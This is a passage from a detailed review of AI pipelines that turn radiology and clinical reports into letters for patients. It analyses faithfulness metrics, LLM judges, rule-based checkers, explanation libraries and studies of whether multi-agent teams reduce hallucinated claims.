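1. A first agent shortens the notes by keeping the sentences that it ranks as most important.
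2. A second agent drafts the summary from the shortened notes.
3. A third flags any sentence with a low attention score. It also asks a language model whether the full notes explicitly support each sentence, and flags those that fail.
4. A fourth revises the flagged sentences, using the shortened notes.
5. A supervising agent decides whether to repeat steps 3 and 4.

The second test in step 3 is essential because attention shows only which words the model weighted most heavily, not whether it copied them correctly. For example, a model could attend closely to "left adrenal nodule" and still write "right".

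Two details in the published method look like problems. The ranking in step 1 averages all the attention weights within a sentence. Since the weights for each word add up to 1, that average comes to 1 for every sentence, so the formula as printed can't rank them. The code presumably does something else. The loop also stops when a round flags no new sentences, so a sentence the fourth agent failed to repair could stay in the summary.

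AgenticSum's gains depend on who was judging. A small Llama model, rating hallucination from 1 to 5 (lower is better), gave it 1.88 on hospital notes, modestly better than the 2.11 for Llama-3.2-3B working alone. AgenticSum scored 4.01 on factual consistency, below the 4.55 of an earlier method called ConTextual. Human raters saw a much larger improvement, with average severity falling from between 3.7 and 4.1 to about 2. But the 23 raters, most of whom had no medical degree, read only three cases, and the first draft in each contained unsupported statements. Their ratings are evidence that the system can repair a bad draft, but not of how often it would improve a typical one.

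Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that their method leaves subtle omissions unaddressed. A finding that step 1 discarded has no sentence to flag.

The support test in step 3 would also cause a problem in text for patients. The model must apply the test without using medical knowledge, which is sensible for a clinical summary. But in a patient's letter, the test would reject definitions such as "a small gland above the kidney", and the system would then remove an explanation that the patient needs. A version for patients would have to treat definitions separately from statements about the patient.

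### Leaving findings out on purpose

A cancer hospital in New Delhi used a simpler design, with carefully written prompts and radiologists to check the output. Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to explain CT reports on colorectal cancer. One prompt produces an English explanation and a second produces a Hindi one. The model must start with the main result, mention whether the tumour has spread and give no treatment advice. When the team revised the prompts, they also told the model to keep qualifiers such as "likely".

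Two senior radiologists then compared the output for 100 new reports with the originals. They judged 97 accurate and approved 92 for release without changes. In one of the three inaccurate cases, the Hindi text assumed that the patient had had an operation. The other two mistakes would have given a cancer patient false bad news. One English text described thickening left by surgery as a return of the cancer, and in the third case the texts in both languages presented a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the disease was progressing. With 100 reports, the true rate of inaccurate explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

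The explanations left out minor incidental findings in 39 of the 100 reports, most often changes after surgery (12%) and kidney cysts (9%). Garg and colleagues describe these omissions as deliberate, since they designed the pipeline to avoid overloading patients with information. They counted them separately from "core diagnostic completeness", which they report as 100%.

There is a good case for leaving out minor findings, because a frightened patient who has to read about four harmless cysts may miss the sentence about the tumour. But patients who also open the original report will find the cysts there without an explanation, and may wonder why nobody mentioned them. The omissions also included incidental lung lesions, in 6% of reports. Colorectal cancer often spreads to the lungs, so a radiologist should judge whether a spot there is minor. In this test, radiologists made that judgment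 only after the model had left the lesions out.

The figure of 100% also needs some care, because in one patient with cancer widely spread through the lining of the abdomen, the explanation omitted a few of the affected sites. The reviewers accepted this to keep the text readable, although their definition of core completeness required all cancer-related findings. A short line at the end ("The report also mentions some minor findings that do not need treatment") would tell the patient that something was left out, as long as a clinician had confirmed that the line was true.

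### Explanations that experts approve in advance

All of these systems write new sentences for each patient, so a hospital that wants human review needs someone to check every letter. With a library, people approve in advance explanations of common terms or findings, and software attaches them to the reports where they apply.

Stanford and Duke use a commercial tool of this kind, Scanslated, in their children's hospitals. Royal Health, a company that offers the tool in its own patient portal, describes how it works in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The reader sees the radiologist's report word for word and can tap underlined terms to open an explanation, often with a diagram. Radiologists have written explanations for more than 11,000 terms, in English and Spanish. The software recognises the terms and uses details such as the type of scan to choose suitable content. It does not summarise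 or reinterpret the report.

In the whole-body MRI screening program that Kierans and colleagues run, the library explains findings instead of single terms. The radiologist marks each finding with a short description and an image number. A language model picks the closest explanation from the library, and a script adds the image. The first page of the patient's version lists the findings that need follow-up. The team curated the explanations, but a software agent in the role of radiologist reviewed them in the validation workflow. A nurse practitioner and a human radiologist still read each patient's draft before it goes out.

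Reviewing a library of explanations can take far less work than reviewing a rewrite of every report. The Stanford and Duke hospitals performed 391,713 imaging exams in just under two years, about 36 for every entry in an 11,000-term library. Because the original report stays on the screen, the tool can't drop a finding or turn "likely" into "certainly". However, the software can attach the wrong explanation to a term. An error in an entry will also reach every patient whose report contains that term, though correcting the entry will fix it for all of them.

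A library explains medical terms without regard to how a particular report uses them. In the invented CT report from the first section, the patient could tap "pulmonary embolism" and read about a dangerous clot, even though the radiologist found none. She could learn what an adenoma is and what an adrenal CT involves, but she would still have to work out that the lump is probably harmless and that she needs another scan because the radiologist isn't sure. A lay rewrite can put those facts in order for her.

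Kierans and colleagues describe a woman who read "splenic artery aneurysm" in her screening report, searched for the term online, concluded that she had a 10% chance of imminent rupture and death, and drove to an emergency room. A good library entry would have been less alarming than her search results, but if it covered such aneurysms only in general, she could not have learned from it how dangerous hers was. Their program partly addresses this problem by using the patient's own report to sort findings by whether they need follow-up.

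Families made limited use of the paediatric tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension*, a news report on the study of August 2026, families viewed the standard report for 50.5% of exams and the interactive version for 9%. They opened the interactive version more often for MRI (19.7%) and CT (18.9%) than for X-rays (5.4%), perhaps because they look for help when a report is long or worrying.

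In a survey, 92.6% of respondents said that the explanations and diagrams improved their understanding, and 91% felt better prepared for follow-up visits. These are ratings of perceived understanding from people who chose to answer, and families who found the tool useless had little reason to respond. The researchers concluded only that it "may improve subjective comprehension".

### What a developer's own test can show

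Most of these tests leave it uncertain whether the extra agents help, because the alternative was weak or absent. Garg and colleagues had no comparison group in their validation, so it can't show whether the fifth version of their prompt was safer than the first. Arias Russi and colleagues used a stronger comparison. They gave the same models one long prompt with instructions for the whole workflow, then compared the results with those of the agents on 100 Cochrane abstracts. The table shows the version in which the evaluator checks every draft, for up to ten rounds. AlignScore is an automated measure of agreement with the source, and higher scores are better.

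| Model | AlignScore, one prompt | AlignScore, agents | Grade level, one prompt | Grade level, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.782 | 0.799 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.770 | 0.795 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.740 | 0.800 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 0.782 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.850 | 0.840 | 9.6 | 12.9 |

With agents, agreement with the abstract rose for four of the five models, but the text became harder to read for all five. Results on other measures were mixed, and Arias Russi and colleagues, who ran no significance tests, call the results inconclusive. Human-written summaries scored only 0.755 for agreement, partly because their writers could draw on the full review, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better summary. The agents also used a lot of computation. A second version, which included a glossary, used about 10 million tokens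 (words or pieces of words) for the 100 abstracts, or about 100,000 for each abstract of under 900 words.

The advantage of agents was therefore smallest where the competing prompt was most thorough. This result comes from one study of research abstracts, with models from 2025 or earlier, and might differ for patients' discharge summaries. But it suggests that when a pipeline in another study beats a one-line prompt, the improvement may come from the agents, the longer instructions or the extra attempts. The developers have also shown that improvement only on the documents and measure they chose.

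## How software checks a rewrite against the original report

The diagnosis codes in the 2024 prototype could match even when a letter named the wrong side of the body. In a more detailed method, software splits the letter into atomic claims, each a single self-contained fact, checks whether the source report supports each one, and averages the results.

### From a letter to a score

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, a study of personalised summaries of medical research, use three labels. A claim scores 1 if the source fully supports it, 0.5 if the source partly supports it and 0 if it does not. The average is the faithfulness score:

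faithfulness = sum of the claims' scores ÷ number of claims

Suppose a pipeline wrote this letter from the invented CT report:

> There is no blood clot in your lungs. A small spot in your right lung has not changed. There is also a lump on your right adrenal gland, a small gland above the kidney. It is an adenoma, a growth that is not cancer.

Four of its claims restate the report:

| Claim in the letter | Wording in the source report | Score |
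|---|---|---|
| There is no blood clot in the lungs. | "No pulmonary embolism" | 1 |
| A small spot in the right lung has not changed. | "right upper lobe nodule, unchanged" | 1 |
| The adrenal lump is an adenoma. | "likely adenoma" | 0.5 |
| The lump is on the right adrenal gland. | "left adrenal nodule" | 0 |

The faithfulness score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625.

That score depends partly on how the software splits the text. If it divided the second claim in two (there is a spot in the right lung; the spot has not changed), the same letter would score 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7. One language model can produce up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another, according to earlier work cited in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same splitter. The score also depends on the letter's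 length. With twelve more correct claims, the letter would score 14.5 ÷ 16, or 0.91, even though it would still put the lump on the wrong side.

Some claims cannot be checked without context, such as "It is an adenoma", where the reader needs to know what "it" is. *MedSNIP* (2026), a paper on fact-checking medical answers, has the model test each claim with the question "If this stood alone, could a reader verify it medically?" and merge any claim that fails with its neighbours. Another of its prompts gives the checker the full answer to clarify what a claim means, but forbids using the answer as evidence, because a mistake in it could then be used to support itself.

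Models are fairly reliable at splitting text into individual claims. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts examined 469 facts that a model had extracted from 200 sentences of research conclusions, and judged 96.4% of them faithful. At that rate, extracting 20 claims from a letter would produce at least one unfaithful claim more than half the time.

### Definitions that the report doesn't contain

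The example letter also claims that the adrenal gland is a small gland above the kidney and that an adenoma is a growth that is not cancer. Both definitions are true, but a checker that compared all six claims with the report would reject them, as AgenticSum's support test would, and the letter's score would fall to 2.5 ÷ 6, or 0.42. Deleting the definitions would return the score to 0.625.

*PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) addresses this problem in plain-language summaries of medical research. In the dataset it used, 44% of the sentences were explanations. The method first separates these from the sentences that simplify the source. It checks the simplifications against the source, and the explanations against medical textbooks and StatPearls, an online reference work for clinicians. To check each sentence, it generates questions, answers them from the reference text and compares the answers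 with the sentence. The method did less well on a second dataset, FareBio.

A single sentence often both reports a finding and explains a term, as in "a lump on your right adrenal gland, a small gland above the kidney". Chan and colleagues, whose team includes Guo, apply the same division to atomic claims instead of sentences. They check explanatory claims against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research, and average the results into a separate factuality score. By this method, the example letter would score 0.625 for faithfulness and, if the search found suitable passages, 1.0 for factuality.

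The search can easily fail, though. A claim scores 0 when the five passages don't support it, and research papers seldom state basic facts such as where the adrenal gland is. A low factuality score can therefore reflect both false explanations and true ones that the search failed to confirm. In Chan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 with an ordinary, non-personalised prompt scored 0.976 for faithfulness but only 0.642 for factuality, which doesn't mean that a third of its explanations were false.

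The sorting step can let an invented statement through. Suppose a letter adds, "The lump has grown since your last scan." Nothing in the report resembles this, so the software might class it as an explanation and look for support in PubMed. It could well find papers showing that adrenal adenomas sometimes grow, and accept the claim. A safer rule is to sort claims by subject. Any statement about the patient must have support in the source report, and the software should check only general medical statements against the literature.

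### Entailment models

The software then has to compare the claim with its source. The method that takes the least computing power is an entailment model, a small language model trained to classify pairs of texts. Given the report's "No pulmonary embolism", the model should classify "There is no blood clot in your lungs" as following from it, "There is a blood clot in your lungs" as contradicting it, and "The spot in your lung is a scar" as neither. The model gives a probability for each of the three answers.

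Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used this method on 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for patients, clinicians and payers such as insurers. The entailment model compared every sentence with the trial record and estimated the probability that the sentence followed from it. The average was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini.

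Taken at face value, the entailment scores mean that most of those sentences had little basis in the record. A human annotator who rated 51 of the outputs judged them much less severely on most points. For example, the average rating for factual accuracy was 2.29 out of 3. The entailment scores correlated only weakly with the annotator's overall ratings (0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53).

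The worst fault the annotator found was unsupported claims, rated 1.55 out of 3 on average. Those ratings had effectively no correlation with the entailment scores (−0.06). According to Williams, an invented but plausible sentence gets a normal score because it contradicts nothing in the record. A good entailment model should classify such a sentence as neither following from the record nor contradicting it, and so give it a low score. But this model scored most sentences low, so a low score did little to identify the invented ones. The correlations are rough because they come from one annotator and 51 outputs, and a larger entailment model might do better.

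This weakness also limits how well the scores can measure improvements. When Williams added related research abstracts to the prompts, the average entailment probability rose by 0.0125. Over 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a rise this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't show whether the models invented less information.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's output according to written instructions. These instructions can set much more specific criteria than an entailment model's three answers. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) includes instructions for checking clinical notes against a transcript of the appointment. A claim counts as supported if the transcript contains the same information or a clinical equivalent, but not if the claim is merely plausible. For example, a note can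 say "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) if the transcript gives a heart rate of 120.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) instructs the judge to separate two faults that a score of 0.5 or 0 can fail to distinguish. The judge first checks whether the quoted source makes the point at all. If it doesn't, the claim is an unsupported addition. If it does, but the claim is more certain than the source, the fault is "strength inflation", a certainty shift. In the example letter, "It is an adenoma" would be strength inflation, which restoring "probably" would fix, while "The spot is a scar" would be an unsupported addition and would need to be deleted. A pipeline that revises its own letters could use this distinction to choose the right correction.

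Language-model judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Chan and colleagues had three medical annotators label 77 claims, and GPT-5.2's labels matched the majority label on 90.9% of them. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 90%. With only 77 claims, GPT-5.2's true agreement rate could be from about 82% to 96%.

A low score does not always mean a bad text, even when agreement on single claims is high. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 103 summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written for clinicians from the symptoms, medicines and measurements that patients logged in an app. A Mistral model judged the summaries and gave some of them 0 for completeness, which would normally suggest that important clinical information was missing. When the team read the low-scoring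 summaries, they found that the main reason was that the prompt had required the patient's name in every sentence, and the summaries used it only in the first.

The judge also gave 23 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness. Some had real errors, such as a wrong body weight or an "upcoming" chemotherapy appointment that the patient had already attended. Others had only broken the rules on names and format. The paper inconsistently describes these rule-breaking cases as a smaller subset and then as the most common cause of lower scores. One of its examples of a real error may be the judge's mistake. Mistral gave a summary a lower score for listing an assessment date as "Nov 21st" when the data had "Nov 21st, 2025", although the dates agree.

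Such errors matter most when a pipeline acts on the score automatically. A letter could go through several more revisions, each of them risky, just to fix a missing name. An ordinary program can check names and format, so the judge would only have to assess the medical content.

People make a similar mistake. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, a clinician rated a summary low for a dosing error, but the model never had access to the medication details the clinician expected.

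### Checking by fixed rules

A checker can also do without a large language model. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, describe one for hospital discharge summaries. It breaks both the summary and the patient's record into short propositions with four parts: a clinical item, what the text reports about it, a value and a time. For each proposition in the summary, a small text encoder finds the closest one in the record. Fixed rules then compare the two. The checker rejects the proposition if, for example:

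- one text affirms something that the other denies;
- a number or unit differs, such as a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 2.1 mg/dL;
- events are in a different order;
- the summary puts two incompatible states at the same time, such as "intubated" and "breathing room air";
- the summary mentions a diagnosis without the treatment it implies, such as pneumonia without antibiotics.

The same input always produces the same verdict, and a reviewer can see which rule a claim failed. An LLM judge guarantees neither. The comparison of numbers contributed most. Without it, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.86 to 0.70.

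The team tested the checker on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries and reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 for recognising supported claims. The purpose of a safety check, however, is to find unsupported claims. The published numbers imply that 944 propositions were unsupported and that the checker approved 288 of them, or 31%. It also rejected 502 supported propositions, which made up 43% of its rejections. Because three-quarters of the propositions were supported, a program that approved everything would have had an F1 of 0.858, slightly above the checker's 0.856.

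Letters to patients would be harder to check. None of the checker's rules compares degrees of certainty, so "likely adenoma" could become "adenoma" without being flagged. Its rule on numbers would reject "just under 2 cm" for a 1.8 cm lump, though that is a reasonable phrase in a letter. The checker would also reject definitions. Zeba and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable in rare and specialised fields such as transplant medicine. It should still be good at catching a letter that says the patient has a blood clot when the report ruled one out.

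### A perfect score with the scan missing

All of the comparisons so far can run on this letter:

> There is no blood clot in your lungs. A 6 mm spot in the upper part of your right lung has not changed. There is also a 1.8 cm lump on your left adrenal gland, which is probably an adenoma.

Every claim in the letter agrees with the source report, so the faithfulness score is 1.0, even though the letter doesn't mention the CT scan that the radiologist recommended. The score measures only precision, whereas the code matching in the 2024 prototype measured only recall.

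To find the omission, software has to check in the other direction too, by splitting the report into claims and looking for each one in the letter. In this example, the report has four main points (no clot, an unchanged lung nodule, a probable adenoma and a recommended scan), and the letter includes three, so its coverage is 0.75. Zeba and colleagues' checker includes such a test, which flags any key diagnosis, treatment or event in the record that the summary omits.

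Simple coverage treats all omissions alike, so someone has to decide which facts the patient can't do without. If the software counted the size of the lung nodule as a separate claim, a letter that left out "6 mm" would lose as much as one that left out the scan. Simple coverage would also penalise the New Delhi pipeline for the minor cysts it left out on purpose.

### Key facts and a jury of models

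In MedFactEval, a method that Grolleau and colleagues developed at Stanford, clinicians decide which facts any good summary must include. For each of 30 hospital patients, one or more senior physicians read the original discharge summary and chose three facts, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. A language model could suggest facts, but the physicians could change or reject them. Ten language models then decided by majority vote whether each fact appeared in an AI-written summary. They voted separately on whether the summary contradicted the fact.

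To test this jury, seven physicians answered the same question about 60 summaries, and their majority served as the standard. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of facts when chance alone would give 50%, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. On summaries written by GPT-4o, the jury's κ with the panel was 0.81. A single physician, compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 0.67. On summaries written by DeepSeek-R1, the jury's κ was 0.75.

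The evidence that the jury does better than one physician is weaker than those figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on GPT-4o's summaries is −0.01 to 0.29, which just includes zero. Grolleau and colleagues claim only that the jury is not worse by more than 0.10. For DeepSeek-R1's summaries, the interval starts at −0.11, slightly beyond that limit, which is hard to reconcile with the published P value of less than 0.001. The test also compared ten models with one person, and the individual models agreed with the panel less than the jury did. A cheaper jury of three models still met the team's standard.

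The choice of facts may be the more important limit for patients' letters. Of the 90 key facts, 46 concerned diagnoses and 36 concerned changes in treatment, but only 5 were follow-up actions, so the test provides little evidence of how well a jury notices when a letter leaves out a follow-up scan. A clinician must also list the facts for every case, which is practical for testing a pipeline on a sample but would add to the review workload if a hospital did it for every letter.

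The same team built a workflow called MedAgentBrief and tested it with the jury. A model first drafts a discharge summary from the admission note and the last progress note. It then reads the remaining progress notes in date order, adds any important information and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it looks for unsupported claims in the summary, and the tags become citations.

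It included more of the key facts than a single prompt did for every model tested, at a higher cost. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 48% to 65%, so 35% of the facts that physicians considered essential were still missing. Contradictions were less common than omissions, at 10% to 25% depending on the system. One summary, for example, described a switch from one blood thinner to another as the start of treatment. Older models wrote these summaries for clinicians, so the rates may not apply to patients' letters today.

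### Grading the risk of the whole text

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method in which the judge grades how much harm a text's errors could do instead of averaging its claims. The grade has four levels, from no risk (no expert review needed) to high risk (an expert must rewrite the text). The judge looks for invented claims, missing claims and statements that exaggerate or understate severity or confidence. Leaving out a scan can put an otherwise correct text at the highest level. The lowest level allows departures from the source that don't affect clinical understanding, such as a harmless definition.

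Physicians' grades are expensive, so the team trained its judges without them. One model writes a clean text and a deliberately damaged one, with the damage, δ, set somewhere between 0 (none) and 1 (dangerous). A second model grades both texts on the same scale without knowing δ. The team kept only the examples on which the two models largely agreed, according to this score:

agreement = 1 − [clean² + (damaged − δ)² + (damaged − clean − δ)²] ÷ 6

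Here "clean" and "damaged" are the second model's grades for the two texts. Perfect grades give a score of 1. If the second model misses the worst possible damage and grades both texts 0, the score is still 0.67 (1 − 2 ÷ 6), so the cut-off for keeping an example needs to be well above 0.67.

Twelve physicians graded 840 test outputs from six tasks. In one task, with 190 outputs, a model had rewritten the conclusions of radiology reports for patients. Training ten models as judges raised their average F1 for telling safe texts from unsafe ones from 66% to 83% across all six tasks, measured against the physicians' grades. Their average F1 for choosing the exact risk level rose from 37% to 51%. On a subset that several physicians had graded, the team found the judge's performance statistically non-inferior to that of a single expert. The training data included simplified findings from chest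 X-ray reports but no simplified radiology conclusions, so the radiology task also tested the judges on a slightly different kind of text. But the averages include five other tasks, such as translation into Spanish and answering questions about medicines, so the judges may be better or worse on radiology letters for patients.

The test outputs also included deliberately damaged texts, so errors were probably more common than in a working pipeline. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flagged texts are false alarms. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 letters, of which 50 are unsafe, and a judge catches 90% of unsafe letters but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The judge would flag 140 letters, of which only 45 would be unsafe, and it would miss the other 5 unsafe letters.

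## Controlled experiments: do more agents, tighter instructions or better data reduce errors?

Once software can count the unsupported statements in a text, researchers can change only one part of a system and see whether the count falls. Developers' own tests rarely isolate the effect of one change, because their pipelines usually differ in several ways from the single prompt they are compared with.

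In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (October 2026), Jang, Joshi and Yu compared one language model working alone with three kinds of agent team. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the teams differed only in the number of agents, their prompts and which agents read whose work.

- **Panel:** a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
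- **Debate:** three agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a final agent decides.
- **Layered:** three agents propose answers, three more write improved versions with the proposals in view, and a final agent combines them.

They ran each arrangement on four models and three tasks, with 200 items per task. The tasks were answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported passages in discharge summaries written for patients. Every system had to explain its answers. A judge model split each explanation into atomic claims and checked them against the patient's documents or, for the exam questions, a reference explanation and medical textbooks.

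The teams beat the single model on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons (three teams, four models, three tasks). Some of the gains were tiny. A team of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash agents got the best result on the exam questions, with 179 of 200 right, compared with 175 for the same model alone.

The explanations did not improve correspondingly. The rate of unsupported or contradictory claims changed clearly (the 95% confidence interval excluded zero) in only 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. About two of 36 comparisons would meet that criterion by chance, so the consistent direction for each model is better evidence than any one result.

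Adding more agents made little difference to the error rate. The table shows the share of claims in the exam explanations that the references contradicted or could neither confirm nor refute. For models working alone, the share was 15.3% with GPT-5.4-mini and 29.7% with Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model.

| Team | GPT-5.4-mini, 3 agents | GPT-5.4-mini, 7 agents | Llama-3.2-3B, 3 agents | Llama-3.2-3B, 7 agents |
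|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 14.8% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Layered | 13.6% | 15.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

Changing the model in a single position had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the final agent in the layered team, with the other agents' text unchanged, the share of exam claims that the references contradicted fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six Llama agents did not improve accuracy on this measure. The rate was also low, at 3.1%, when Llama combined the work of GPT-5.4-mini agents, so it was high only when the final agent and the agents before it all used a weak model.

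### Showing a model its own mistakes

Jang and colleagues think the model matters more than how the agents are arranged because, in every team, a model reads text written by copies of itself and decides what to keep. They therefore expect a team to improve only as far as its model can revise. To test this, they prompted each model with the errors that the judge had flagged in its solo explanations and had it answer the same items again. For exam questions, the prompt also included the reference passage that a claim contradicted.

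The table shows the error rates before and after, and in the last column the average effect of working in a team.

| Model | Contradicts medical references | References can't settle it | Contradicts patient's documents | Average change in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% → 2.0% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 7.3% → 5.7% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% → 3.8% | 14.7% → 12.3% | 5.0% → 3.6% | +0.2 points |
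| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% → 7.2% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% → 12.6% | 15.8% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 20.2% | +1.7 points |

None of Llama's changes was distinguishable from chance. Llama also tended to add errors. It introduced 29 pairs of contradictory claims in 180 answers that it rewrote for other reasons, while GPT-5.4-mini introduced 9 in 158.

The four models ranked in the same order for how much they gained from correction and how well they did in teams. That would happen by chance once in 24 times, and Jang and colleagues say only that it is consistent with their explanation. Some of the improvement from correction may also have come simply from answering again. They re-ran only the answers with flagged errors, which a fresh attempt would often improve anyway, and they used a lower temperature. That would not explain why Llama failed to improve.

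A short calculation shows why revision can go either way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, models a round of discussion with two fixed rates, the share of wrong answers that it repairs (r) and the share of right answers that it spoils (s). If a share p of the answers is right beforehand, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × s

A round of revision helps only if p, the share of answers already correct, is below r ÷ (r + s), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and s is the share of correct answers it makes wrong. The same calculation applies to the claims in a patient's letter. Suppose that 95% of a draft's claims are correct, and that a revision corrects 40% of the wrong claims but introduces errors into 4% of the correct ones. Accuracy then changes by 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.04 = −0.018, falling to 93.2%. If the revision introduces errors into only 1% of the correct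 claims, accuracy rises to about 96%. A revision of a mostly correct draft must therefore leave nearly all the correct claims intact to improve accuracy, which is an argument for AgenticSum's approach of rewriting only the doubtful sentences.

### Finding the mistakes in the first place

In a working pipeline, agents have to find errors themselves, without being given a list. The third task in Jang and colleagues' experiment tested whether they could, using 200 patient summaries from *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Doctors had written half of the summaries, and language models had written the other half. Two sixth-year medical students had marked every passage that the hospital's account of the stay did not support, 400 in all.

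The score was F1. Precision here is the share of flagged passages that the students had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked passages that the system flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.415 alone and 0.497 in its best team, the highest of any system. If the team's precision and recall were equal, about half of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss about 200 of the 400 passages. A system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.36 would have nearly the same F1, but it would raise fewer false alarms and miss almost two-thirds of the passages.

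Adding other agents would improve a checking agent built on this model, but even the best team would be a poor last safeguard for a letter that no clinician reads. The score may somewhat understate the checker's performance, because the task is partly a matter of opinion. The two students agreed on only a little more than half of the annotations before discussing their differences. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that the doctors' summaries also contained many statements that were probably true but appeared elsewhere in the record.

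The experiment has other limits for anyone building a patient pipeline. Jang and colleagues scored the explanations behind the answers, not finished letters, and they did not measure omissions. On the two tasks with patient documents, they counted claims that contradicted the documents but not claims that the documents didn't mention, which are a common fault in lay rewrites. They ran each system once per item, without tools and with the models' reasoning modes off, and models that reason before answering might revise better. The judge agreed with the two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the annotators gave the same label only 64% of the time when checking claims against a reference.

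### Discussion or just more attempts?

Other research had suggested that teams of agents would do better than this. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. This method outperformed a single model on six tests, including one of factual accuracy in biographies of computer scientists.

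A debate also produces several answers where a single model produces one. A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, in which the same model answers the question several times, without discussion, and the most common answer is chosen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results that Choi and colleagues had published in 2025, covering 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote also used less computing than the debate. Across nine published studies, a multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over repeated sampling.

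*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports much the same for 23 models. Debate raised scores by 3 to 7 points on three of four tests, but voting on nine independent answers did at least as well. Discussion can also do harm, because agents give way to the majority. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a debate among copies of one model used 3.1 times as many tokens as self-correction without debate and was less accurate on hard arithmetic problems. The larger of two models conformed more. In medicine, agents might adopt one another's unsupported findings until the whole group agrees on them. Jang and colleagues cite *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) for this danger.

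Not all the evidence points this way. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points at equal computing cost, and a layered arrangement beat it by 2.7. The 1.3 points were within the margin of uncertainty, according to Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*

There is also a theoretical reason to expect teams to help in some cases and not in others. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a basic result in information theory. If C is everything a single agent can read, M is a message that another agent writes from it, and Y is the right answer, then

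information about Y in C ≥ information about Y in M

An agent that sees only the message can't recover what the message left out. LAMP-MedQA's simplifier has this limitation because it never receives the discharge summary. But the inequality assumes a perfect reader, and real models can miss things in long or cluttered documents, so dividing the reading among agents might help. When Tran and Kiela gave all systems the same reasoning budget, a single agent matched or beat every team at all but the smallest budget. Teams became competitive when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the text. This suggests that a team would help more with a month of hospital notes than with a three-line CT report.

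Pavlíček and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the work of a checking agent. Their systems read fixed evidence and decided whether it supported each of 300 public claims. One small model was right on 186 claims. A vote among five of its answers raised the total to 196. Letting a team with opposing roles and an auditor overrule the single model instead gave 195, at a similar cost. The team improved on the single model's total even though it overturned four or five of every hundred correct verdicts. A model from the same family, three times the size, got only 156 right because it declined to decide much more often.

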